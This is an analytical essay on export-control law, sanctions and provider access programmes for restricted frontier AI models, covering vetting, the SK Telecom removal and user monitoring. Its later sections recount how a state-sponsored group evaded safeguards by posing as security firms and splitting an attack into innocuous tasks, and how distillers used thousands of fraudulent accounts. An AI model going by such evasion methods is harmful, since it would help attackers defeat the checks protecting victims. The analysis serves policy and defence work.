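Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers such answers. Information counts as technology based on what it is necessary for, whether a person or a machine produced it. The same test applies to "technical data" under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's separate rules for defence items. The cloud opinions do not conflict with this reading. The National Law Review points out that a cloud provider can export technology without sending any software. Under the 2009 opinion, it adds, technology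 can take the form of instructions or consulting, and a model's answer can easily be either.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether models produce controlled technical data. Its researchers worked with an expert who had classified defence items for the State Department, and asked straightforward questions of public models from four leading American developers. Every model gave information that probably counted as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapons or military equipment. The researchers used no jailbreaks, and they did not build anything to check that the answers were correct. The test shows that the legal problem is real, but not how useful the answers would be to a weapons programme.

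The same article argues that the company that developed and deployed the model is the exporter, because the foreign user is the recipient and the company decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability is strict, so a company would not automatically escape it by showing that the user jailbroke the model. The company also cannot always rely on the exception for published information, because a model may combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and giving an answer to one customer does not publish it.

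This legal theory is better than the one in the June letter, but it justifies a much smaller restriction. Lutnick's licence requirement covered the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. The Harvard Law Review adds that answers a model has not yet given are only potentially accessible, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

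The theory is also hard to apply. Experts may need hours to decide whether a single document is controlled, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A provider cannot make that decision reliably for every answer, and blocking every subject the rules cover would make the model far less useful. The article therefore recommends stricter duties for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest. That seems right, because a rule requiring perfect classification would probably push providers towards excluding foreigners altogether.

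### Three cases

An Indian engineer on a work visa maintains a model's weights at a laboratory in California. If the weights are technology, giving her access to them is probably a release, and therefore a deemed export to India. Her employer could argue that weights resemble object code, because they are numbers that a computer runs and people can't read. But Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review treat them as technology.

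She would still need a licence only if a control applied, and the government has dropped the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. An "is informed" letter could impose a control overnight. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. Just Security's article suggests technology control plans, which combine staff screening, logs, training and audits. Universities and defence companies already use these plans to manage access by foreign employees.

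The 2016 rule exempts some releases to employees abroad who are citizens only of close American military allies. A French engineer who works permanently at an authorised company in London may therefore not need separate permission.

A German bank sends its own code to a hosted model and gets back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. On the ordinary reading of the regulations, this is not an export of the model, because the model stays where it is. The bank does not need permission to send its code in, since the 2016 rule confirms that the regulations do not control imports. Advice on repairing banking software is also unlikely to be controlled technology. Under the June letter, however, the bank would have needed a licence to use the model.

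Small changes to the service could change the result. The National Law Review notes that some cloud platforms load software onto the customer's computer to make the service faster, and sending that software abroad is subject to the regulations. The bank might also ask for a working exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers answers that help someone develop tools for cyberattacks, so the exploit could need a licence even if the list of flaws did not.

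Of the three cases, the answer itself is most likely to be controlled when a British tester asks an American model, with its safeguards off, how to design a missile guidance system and the model answers accurately. The tester's good motives do not change the nature of the information, and the exception for published information does not cover anything new the model has worked out. Flying the tester to California would not solve the problem, because the provider would then be giving controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States. The export rules on American help with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons might also apply. A provider that invites a foreign tester to look for dangerous answers therefore needs to settle the licensing question before the test begins.

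### Sanctions law

The United States also controls foreign dealings through sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Sanctions suit hosted access better than export controls in one respect. They can apply to services as well as items, so officials would not need to argue that a chat with the model releases its weights. The Russia sanctions already cover some "cloud-based services", according to the Harvard Law Review.

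Sanctions law would be hard to use against a model because the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), stops the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, both Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials. Export law has no equivalent limit, although its exception for published material serves a similar purpose.

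An order against all foreigners would have other problems too. In Executive Order 13873, the president has already declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology, but that order was designed for imports and requires agencies to identify particular adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Sanctions would be better suited to cutting off a named Russian company than to stopping a Canadian programmer from using Fable 5.

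Sanctions can cover cloud services, but Commerce could not convincingly argue from this that export controls can too. The two systems rest on different statutes, and the sanctions term "transaction" is broader than the export-control term "release". The Russia sanctions also show that the government can name cloud services explicitly when it wants to restrict them.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the United States on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic was not a party. Legion's Canadian developers work from Canada, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

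Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It disputed that cloud access is a release and relied on the exemption for informational materials. It asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order against enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

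The court never had to decide any of this, because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims once the controls were lifted (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026).

Anthropic could have brought a more direct challenge, but it negotiated instead. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may be the better strategy for other companies, since it may produce a faster result than a lawsuit. This is sensible advice for one company, but if every provider follows it, Commerce can keep using a doubtful legal theory without having to defend it in court.

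### Bills and rules that would settle the question

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power over remote use that the June letter assumed it already had. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill covers a foreign person who uses a network to access an item subject to American jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. On that wording, a Canadian in San Jose could be covered if the servers were in Virginia. Coverage also depends on the user's degree of knowledge, which must amount to at least negligence.

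Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. That evidence is useful but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access. BIS's own opinions on cloud computing are better evidence that it lacks the power.

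The bill's sponsors are mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips through the cloud, but the House bill is broad enough to cover models too. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes it as covering goods, software and technology whose use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate version, S. 3519, may be narrower. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure services as too limited even for computing power. A definition written for rented chips could leave it unclear whether a model offered as a service is covered.

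The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July, when Freshfields said it had a meaningful chance of becoming law. If it passes, BIS will still have to write regulations specifying which items, countries and uses need a licence, so foreign customers would not know from the Act alone whether they could use a restricted model.

BIS could also act without Congress. It could put the published thresholds that Mayer Brown suggests into 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then know which models were controlled, but the rule would not settle whether a user's prompt causes an export. To settle that, BIS would have to change its definition of release or abandon the explanation it gave in 2016, and a court might still find that the new reading went beyond the 2018 Act. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, though he doubted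 that more regulation "equates to more national security".

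## Who is admitted and what they must agree to

Anthropic and OpenAI already admit foreign users to restricted models under their own programmes and contracts, although Congress and the courts have not settled what counts as an export. Both companies have changed their terms quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic itself chose about 50 organisations to admit. By October a freelance security researcher with a passport and a paid account could apply to use a newer Mythos model.

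### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives organisations that maintain important software access to a restricted model, so they can fix flaws before attackers have anything as capable. Anthropic names 11 outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations joined them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their code could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. The announcement does not list those requirements or give the number of members in each country, though at least 15 of the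 new members must have been foreign.

A few of the foreign members are known. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* lists the Korean members as SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix and the government's Korea Internet and Security Agency. None of these reports gives the terms foreign members accepted or shows whether a foreign bank would get the same terms as JPMorganChase.

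Membership is valuable because a member can find and fix its own flaws before its competitors can. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes such selective access as a new centre of power in the security industry. Since the June restrictions, the US government has also had a say in who is admitted.

In August Anthropic began offering a more limited kind of access that does not require membership. Customers of its Claude Security product, or of a partner's security tool, can have Mythos 5 scan code and receive a suggested patch or an alert, but they cannot give the model their own instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. That seems right for ordinary customers, and this limited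 access may be all that a foreign hospital needs to get its software repaired. But a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software is also useful to an attacker, so the safety of this arrangement depends heavily on the rule that Claude Security customers scan only code they own.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing members are chosen for their importance, but anyone who does security work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Since October the programme has had three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards.

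According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona, an outside identity-checking company, holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform when it needs to.

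Applicants for the middle tier, Red Team Access, must also prove that they do offensive security work. A security firm can show that it was recently credited with discovering a publicly catalogued flaw, or that it holds a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks and that its staff work on devices it controls.

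The top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government". A German grid operator that wants this access to test its own control systems therefore needs approval from an American company working with the US government.

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. The guide sets no nationality, location or ownership test specific to the programme, but Anthropic's general rules on whom it serves still apply.

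### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber. It is now the access programme within Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Daybreak Red customers can apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber.

| Access | Who can apply | Work that meets fewer refusals | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | None by default |
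| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | 25 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | None stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | None stated |
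| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | The same kinds of work, on a specialised model | None stated |

The two companies treat their strongest general models differently. Anthropic lets approved individuals use Mythos but limits the kinds of work the model will do. OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra's standard safeguards on for Daybreak Blue users unless their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards relax only if the organisation has Red approval and the user turns Red on for that request. OpenAI says individuals can't apply for Red, although a few have it as exceptions. A freelance researcher can therefore use Astra like any other customer, but gets fewer refusals only on other models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

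Companies applying for access first complete a "know your business" check run by Persona. OpenAI then does its own review and tells the company which tier, models and users it has approved (OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*). Individuals must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They also go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. People who don't meet the requirements can still use ChatGPT with its ordinary limits.

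OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these checks will not stop all misuse. They can also admit or refuse applicants in error. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again. In a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant who had apparently passed Persona's check reported that OpenAI still refused access. Support staff replied that they could neither explain nor override the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now allows another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still cannot reverse a decision.

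OpenAI's guides don't say how many users Daybreak has, in the United States or abroad. They say it is unavailable in some regions but don't name them.

### What users promise

OpenAI publishes the addendum that business customers accept when they join Trusted Access for Cyber. The addendum adds terms only for government work, with none specific to banks or to customers in Europe, Japan, South Korea or India. It forms part of OpenAI's general services agreement, or of a private enterprise agreement if the customer has signed one, so a large foreign bank may have negotiated terms that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's guide describes the conditions of its programme, but applicants accept the contract itself in an online portal.

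OpenAI grants access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Customers may test systems they own, operate, or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic ties its approval to the uses the applicant described. In an approval email that a customer posted online, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic reserves the right to "revoke or narrow" the relaxed safeguards if the customer uses the model for anything else.

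These promises are hard to check from a prompt. A request to break into a server looks much the same whether the server belongs to the user, a client or a victim. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest team can falsely confirm this.

Customers must also agree to protect their accounts, because stealing an approved customer's login is easier than passing the checks. Under Anthropic's lowest tier, organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, that tier bans long-lived keys and requires staff to sign in by a method that resists phishing.

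Rules on onward transfer, in which an authorised user passes access, outputs or copies to someone else, are uneven. The OpenAI addendum forbids customers to share their credentials, or to "share or sell access to the capabilities" with third parties, without written consent. It does not mention the model's outputs, so if a customer gave a finished exploit to its parent company, OpenAI would have to object on other grounds, such as the limits on what the model may be used for.

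Anthropic addresses services to clients more directly. Approval initially covers only a customer's own security work. With separate approval, a firm may offer a managed service, in which its staff use the model and the client receives only work those staff have reviewed. A firm in the lowest tier can also seek approval for a product that uses the model, if the firm's customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

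Neither OpenAI's addendum nor Anthropic's guide specifically bans distillation, though the companies' general terms may. Without such a ban, OpenAI could still argue that training a rival model is not a defensive security purpose, but that argument would be weaker against a security company that trained a small model for its own defence team. The contract should expressly forbid distillation because a company could keep using a distilled copy after losing access to the original model.

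OpenAI's customers must also "immediately notify" the company if they suspect that someone has used their access without permission or for an unapproved purpose. They must report material changes to the information on their application. This could reveal a customer's takeover by a foreign company, but only if the application asked about ownership.

Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Customers in the Cyber Verification Program can keep existing exemptions from this rule, and Anthropic plans a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). Without an exemption or that system, a foreign bank must let an American company hold a month of its prompts, which may describe flaws the bank has not yet fixed. OpenAI handles requests for no retention separately from Daybreak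 approval, and projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without retention generally need an additional safety-processing arrangement.

Government users must also agree to use OpenAI's government tier only for defensive work that supports an approved mission or protected infrastructure, not for offensive operations. The same limits apply to contractors. The addendum does not distinguish between American and foreign governments, so OpenAI can decide which ones to approve. Most customers also agree to cover third-party claims over misuse of their access, without the usual limit on liability, but OpenAI exempts governments that cannot lawfully agree to this.

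### Four admission tests

Whoever decides on access can consider an applicant's nationality, location, ownership or purpose. Each is a proxy for the provider's concern that the model's abilities will end up with someone who would misuse them.

**Nationality.** The June letter restricted access by nationality alone. It excluded the Canadian developers at Legion and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but would have admitted an American working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic has since introduced identity checks, but they do not make a nationality rule much easier to apply. Anthropic accepts a driving licence, which does not generally prove citizenship, and only one user verifies their identity on behalf of an organisation. To enforce the rule on a 75-person red team, Anthropic would need to check every member or rely on their employer.

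Providers can easily and automatically estimate a user's location from their internet address. But an address shows only where a connection joins the internet, so someone in Shanghai can appear to be in Singapore by renting a server there. GPT-6 Cyber's restriction to approved networks is better because a stolen key works only on those networks. It still does not stop an intruder who is already inside the customer's network. A location test also shuts out hospitals and independent researchers in unsupported countries, however they would use the model.

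**Ownership.** In September 2025, Anthropic said it would refuse any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region Anthropic does not support, such as China. For example, a software firm in Dublin is excluded if it belongs to a Singapore holding company that is mostly owned by a Beijing company. Anthropic had already refused to serve these regions, but companies from them could still reach its models through subsidiaries registered elsewhere.

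The rule makes sense because a Chinese parent could be legally compelled to hand over what its subsidiary learns. But it also excludes a majority Chinese-owned European manufacturer, even if its security team works independently and protects millions of European customers. And a company with a 40 per cent Chinese shareholder may be under more Chinese influence than that manufacturer. Anthropic framed the rule in terms of control, so it could refuse such a company too, but influence is much harder to prove than a shareholding.

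**Purpose.** Glasswing, the Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak mostly judge applicants by their purpose. This test comes closest to the real concern, and it lets a provider admit a foreign defender for limited work instead of choosing between full access and none. But attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A state that wants access could set up a small testing firm, wait a year, hire two certified testers and do some honest work for clients to earn a reference. That firm could pass the test, while an able researcher without certificates or a public record could fail it.

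Together, these tests would make access harder to get and leave the provider with a named organisation whose use it can monitor and cut off, but no combination of them would stop a patient state with a good front company. Purpose and ownership seem more useful criteria than nationality, which excludes many harmless users and is weak evidence of whom a user works for.

### SK Telecom

These tests may settle little, as the case of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, shows. Shortly after the company joined Glasswing in early June, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke its access. Anthropic complied at once, and officials had not threatened export controls at that point, according to sources quoted in WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026). The *Washington Post* reported on 15 June that officials had found a South Korean carrier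 with alleged Chinese links among the Mythos users. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's summary of that report, the discovery made the government lose trust in Anthropic and helped lead to the ban on all foreigners.

The public evidence linking SK Telecom to China is thin. James (2026), in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, reports that the carrier earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. He says the security concern is about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The group also held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. Korean journalists suspected another reason for the concern, equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which all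 three Korean mobile carriers reportedly have in their fixed-line networks. SK Telecom denied any connection with China.

Based on public information, SK Telecom passes most of the tests. It is from an allied country and would use the model domestically to defend a network that millions of people depend on. Anthropic's ownership rule would not exclude it either, because the rule depends on who owns the customer, and SK Telecom's parent is Korean. The Chinese interests belong to SK Telecom's sister companies.

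A broader rule against companies whose corporate group has large Chinese interests would exclude SK Telecom, but it would also exclude SK hynix, which belongs to the same group and makes chips that AI companies need. SK hynix got access to Mythos in the same expansion, and none of these accounts mentions a request to remove it. Either officials had information about SK Telecom in particular, or they applied the concern inconsistently.

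Anthropic had its own reason to be careful about how the decision looked, because SK Telecom was one of its investors. SK Telecom invested $100 million in 2023 and about $200 million in total. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) reports that its stake was worth around $3.75 billion after Anthropic's stock market debut in November. A national carrier easily meets Glasswing's standard of importance, so the investment doesn't show that Anthropic did SK Telecom a favour. But a provider should have someone independent check any decision to give its own shareholders access to a scarce and valuable model.

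The government could have asked for narrower conditions instead of a complete exclusion. Anthropic could have restricted access to a named security team on a network without Huawei equipment, and forbidden the team to share results with the rest of SK Group. Those conditions would address both concerns that journalists have reported. If officials had evidence against someone on the team, the conditions would not be enough and removal was reasonable.

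SK Telecom had little chance to argue for such an arrangement. It told Kyunghyang Shinmun that it could hardly verify claims by anonymous officials in the foreign press. Anthropic seems not to have regarded the company as untrustworthy, since the agreement it signed with South Korea's science ministry on 17 June named SK Telecom as a local partner. A government that wants a foreign company removed should at least tell the company which fact is disqualifying, unless doing so would expose an intelligence source. The company could then sell a business, replace equipment or correct a mistake.

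### Foreign employees of American laboratories

A foreign engineer at an American laboratory may handle the weights, the source code or an unreleased model, so she could do more damage than almost any customer. None of the four tests shows whether she can be trusted. A nationality test excludes her because she is foreign, and the other three admit her because she works in California, her employer is American and her job is to build the model.

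The Trump administration has been inconsistent about such employees. Officials considered barring them from frontier models but left the idea out of the June executive order because industry objected, according to a report in The Information cited by Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The letter of 12 June then barred them from two models. Yet a week earlier, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 had directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, which could include help with vetting staff.

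Homeland Security Newswire's article proposes that the government publish a clear, risk-based framework for vetting foreign employees. One reason is that export controls can cover a model's answers even when they don't cover the model, so a foreign employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon could receive a deemed export. Under such a framework, the laboratory would vet that tester, or an engineer who can copy the weights, much more closely than a colleague who works on the billing system.

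Government help would make companies' background checks more thorough, because an employer can confirm a degree and call a former manager but cannot search intelligence files for a link to a foreign security service.

The proposal faces serious objections. Vetting could take months, especially when an applicant's records are in a country that won't cooperate, and a good researcher may accept a job elsewhere in the meantime. Officials who wanted a ban could also get much the same result by leaving cases undecided, which is plausible because the administration considered a ban. A published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce the risk.

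Vetting only foreigners would also miss Americans who steal the weights for money or out of conviction. Supporters can reply that a foreign state has more power over someone whose parents still live there. That is a good reason to ask about foreign ties, but some Americans have them too. It would be better to vet everyone who can reach the weights or run the most dangerous tests, and to treat nationality as one factor among several. Anthropic already does something similar by requiring customer organisations in its two higher tiers to attest to background checks, which its guide does not limit to foreign staff.

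The proposal also has a legal gap, because passing a security check does not satisfy a licence requirement. If Commerce sent another letter like the one of 12 June, a laboratory would have to shut out even its vetted foreign engineers. Commerce closed this gap for Anthropic on 26 June by exempting the company's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. A vetting framework would therefore need a general exemption for employees who pass the check, and Commerce would have to adopt that exemption before the next emergency.

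## Monitoring of authorised users

A customer that passes every admission test can still turn dishonest, lose a password or run an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. Providers therefore use hosted access to keep monitoring users after admitting them.

### From login to report

Monitoring starts with a verified identity. OpenAI ties each Daybreak approval to a named organisation, workspace and project, so it can trace a suspicious request to a customer it has already checked.

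The provider can then log the prompts, the answers and the model's tool calls, which are instructions to other programs, such as to scan a server or open a file. It also receives whatever those programs return to the model. It doesn't see what the user does with an answer elsewhere, or which other models the user consults.

Classifiers check each request as it arrives. Slower systems compare requests across days and accounts, because a series of harmless-looking questions can add up to an attack. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then starts another to ask about remote access or what security tools can detect.

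When the automated systems flag a session, a human reviewer can look for an innocent explanation, such as a contract to test the server in question. If there isn't one, the provider can warn the customer, apply stricter limits, suspend the account or report the activity to a government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a step short of suspension, in which the company makes suspicious users verify their identity and bans those who fail. The company also shares intelligence about some cases with authorities and other companies.

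### What the providers promise on retention and review

Comparing requests over time requires someone to store them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers from Mythos 5 and every version of Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic then deletes them automatically, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. The rule also applies when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. After the June launch, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, blocked requests to both models from customers who had not agreed to share data.

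By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic's general storage rules allow it to keep flagged prompts and answers well beyond 30 days, for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

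In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the 30-day rule but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Three weeks later it offered eligible customers a temporary exemption for the Fable models, though not for Mythos. Live classifiers still check those customers' requests, but the exemption removes the stored record that Anthropic had called essential. The company was apparently willing to accept some risk to keep its customers.

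OpenAI, by contrast, promised that under zero data retention it would not keep eligible customers' prompts or answers after processing a request, even for its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company retains for manual review and legal reporting. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately, so they would miss the pattern in Houze's example. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI warned in April of extra restrictions on some cyber functions where it cannot see how customers use them.

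### Why most flags are false alarms

Because abuse is rare, even a good classifier is hard to use. In a hypothetical case, a provider handles one million sessions, 100 of them abusive. If its classifier catches 95 per cent of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it flags 95 abusive sessions and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

The classifier flags 95 of the 100 abusive sessions and 9,999 (1 per cent) of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive 10,094 sessions, of which fewer than one in a hundred is abusive. At ten minutes per session, one person would need about a working year to read them all. If the provider suspended every flagged user without review, nearly all of those suspended would be innocent.

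A narrow declared purpose reduces false alarms. Suppose customers may only look for flaws in their own software, which they have registered with the provider. The classifier can then check the target of a request against the register instead of inferring from the wording whether the request is hostile. If this cuts the rate of false flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, reviewers receive about 1,095 sessions, of which 95, or roughly one in twelve, are abusive.

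Knowing who the users are also lets the provider count flags by customer. Suppose the million sessions come from 10,000 customers with 100 sessions each, and one customer is responsible for all the abuse. Even with the original classifier, an innocent customer gets one false flag on average, while the abuser gets about 95. A provider that reviews only customers with ten or more flags will almost certainly have only the abuser to investigate.

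That calculation assumes the classifier's mistakes are random, which they aren't. An honest penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, could easily collect dozens of flags. Reviewers would then need the declared purpose, and preferably the client's confirmation, to distinguish the tester from an abuser. Counting flags also fails if an abuser can spread the work over many apparently unrelated accounts, so it depends on reliable identity checks.

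Successful vetting lowers the share of flags that are correct. If it keeps out nine-tenths of the abuse, only 10 of the million sessions are abusive. The improved classifier then produces about 1,010 flags, nine or ten of them correct, so the share of real cases falls below one in a hundred again. The service is much safer, but its reviewers see almost nothing except false alarms and may stop reading carefully.

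### What monitoring has caught

The public evidence consists mainly of cases that providers caught, so it can't show how many they missed. One set of figures covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and includes only cases with enough detail to study. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and human investigation.

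The best-known case involved a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and identified as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

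The operators had pretended to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests and had split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation extended, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and authorities.

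Monitoring stopped the campaign, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. A vetted-access programme might have done better, because the provider could have asked the supposed security firm for proof of its clients' permission. A good front company might have forged that proof, though.

Vetting the customer also does not help if someone else is using its account. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole an AI key from one company's software supplier and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now requires weekly key changes in its lowest cyber tier, which should shorten such an episode unless the thief is still inside the network and can steal the new key.

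### Distillation campaigns

Distillation should be easier to detect because it takes many exchanges. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a business customer. Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses, synchronised timing and other technical details.

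Anthropic's monitoring caught the MiniMax campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. But detecting a campaign does not necessarily end it. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale, so providers have to rely mostly on their own detection and bans.

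Such counts are also uncertain, as the Alibaba case shows. In June, Anthropic told senators and White House officials that Alibaba's operators had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts the number of exchanges between April and June at 28.8 million. In September, Anthropic reported more than 151 million between May and July. The periods differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but outsiders can't tell how much of the increase was new traffic and how much was older traffic that Anthropic linked to Alibaba later.

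The September report attributes more than 23 million further exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, have reported distillation attacks.

All the campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted models on general sale. The company saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging for restricted access, because a laboratory can't easily hide thousands of fake customers in a programme with a few hundred members. It is weak evidence about an authorised customer that copies answers slowly or takes a single valuable exploit, because neither requires the volume of activity that exposed the Chinese laboratories.

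### The limits of detection

A classifier cannot tell legitimate work from misuse when the same request could serve either. Anthropic's September report describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins for what they presented as largely medical purposes, in work that could have produced medicines or poisons. The biological classifier allowed most of it, as intended, because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for operating from unsupported regions and concluded that it should offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

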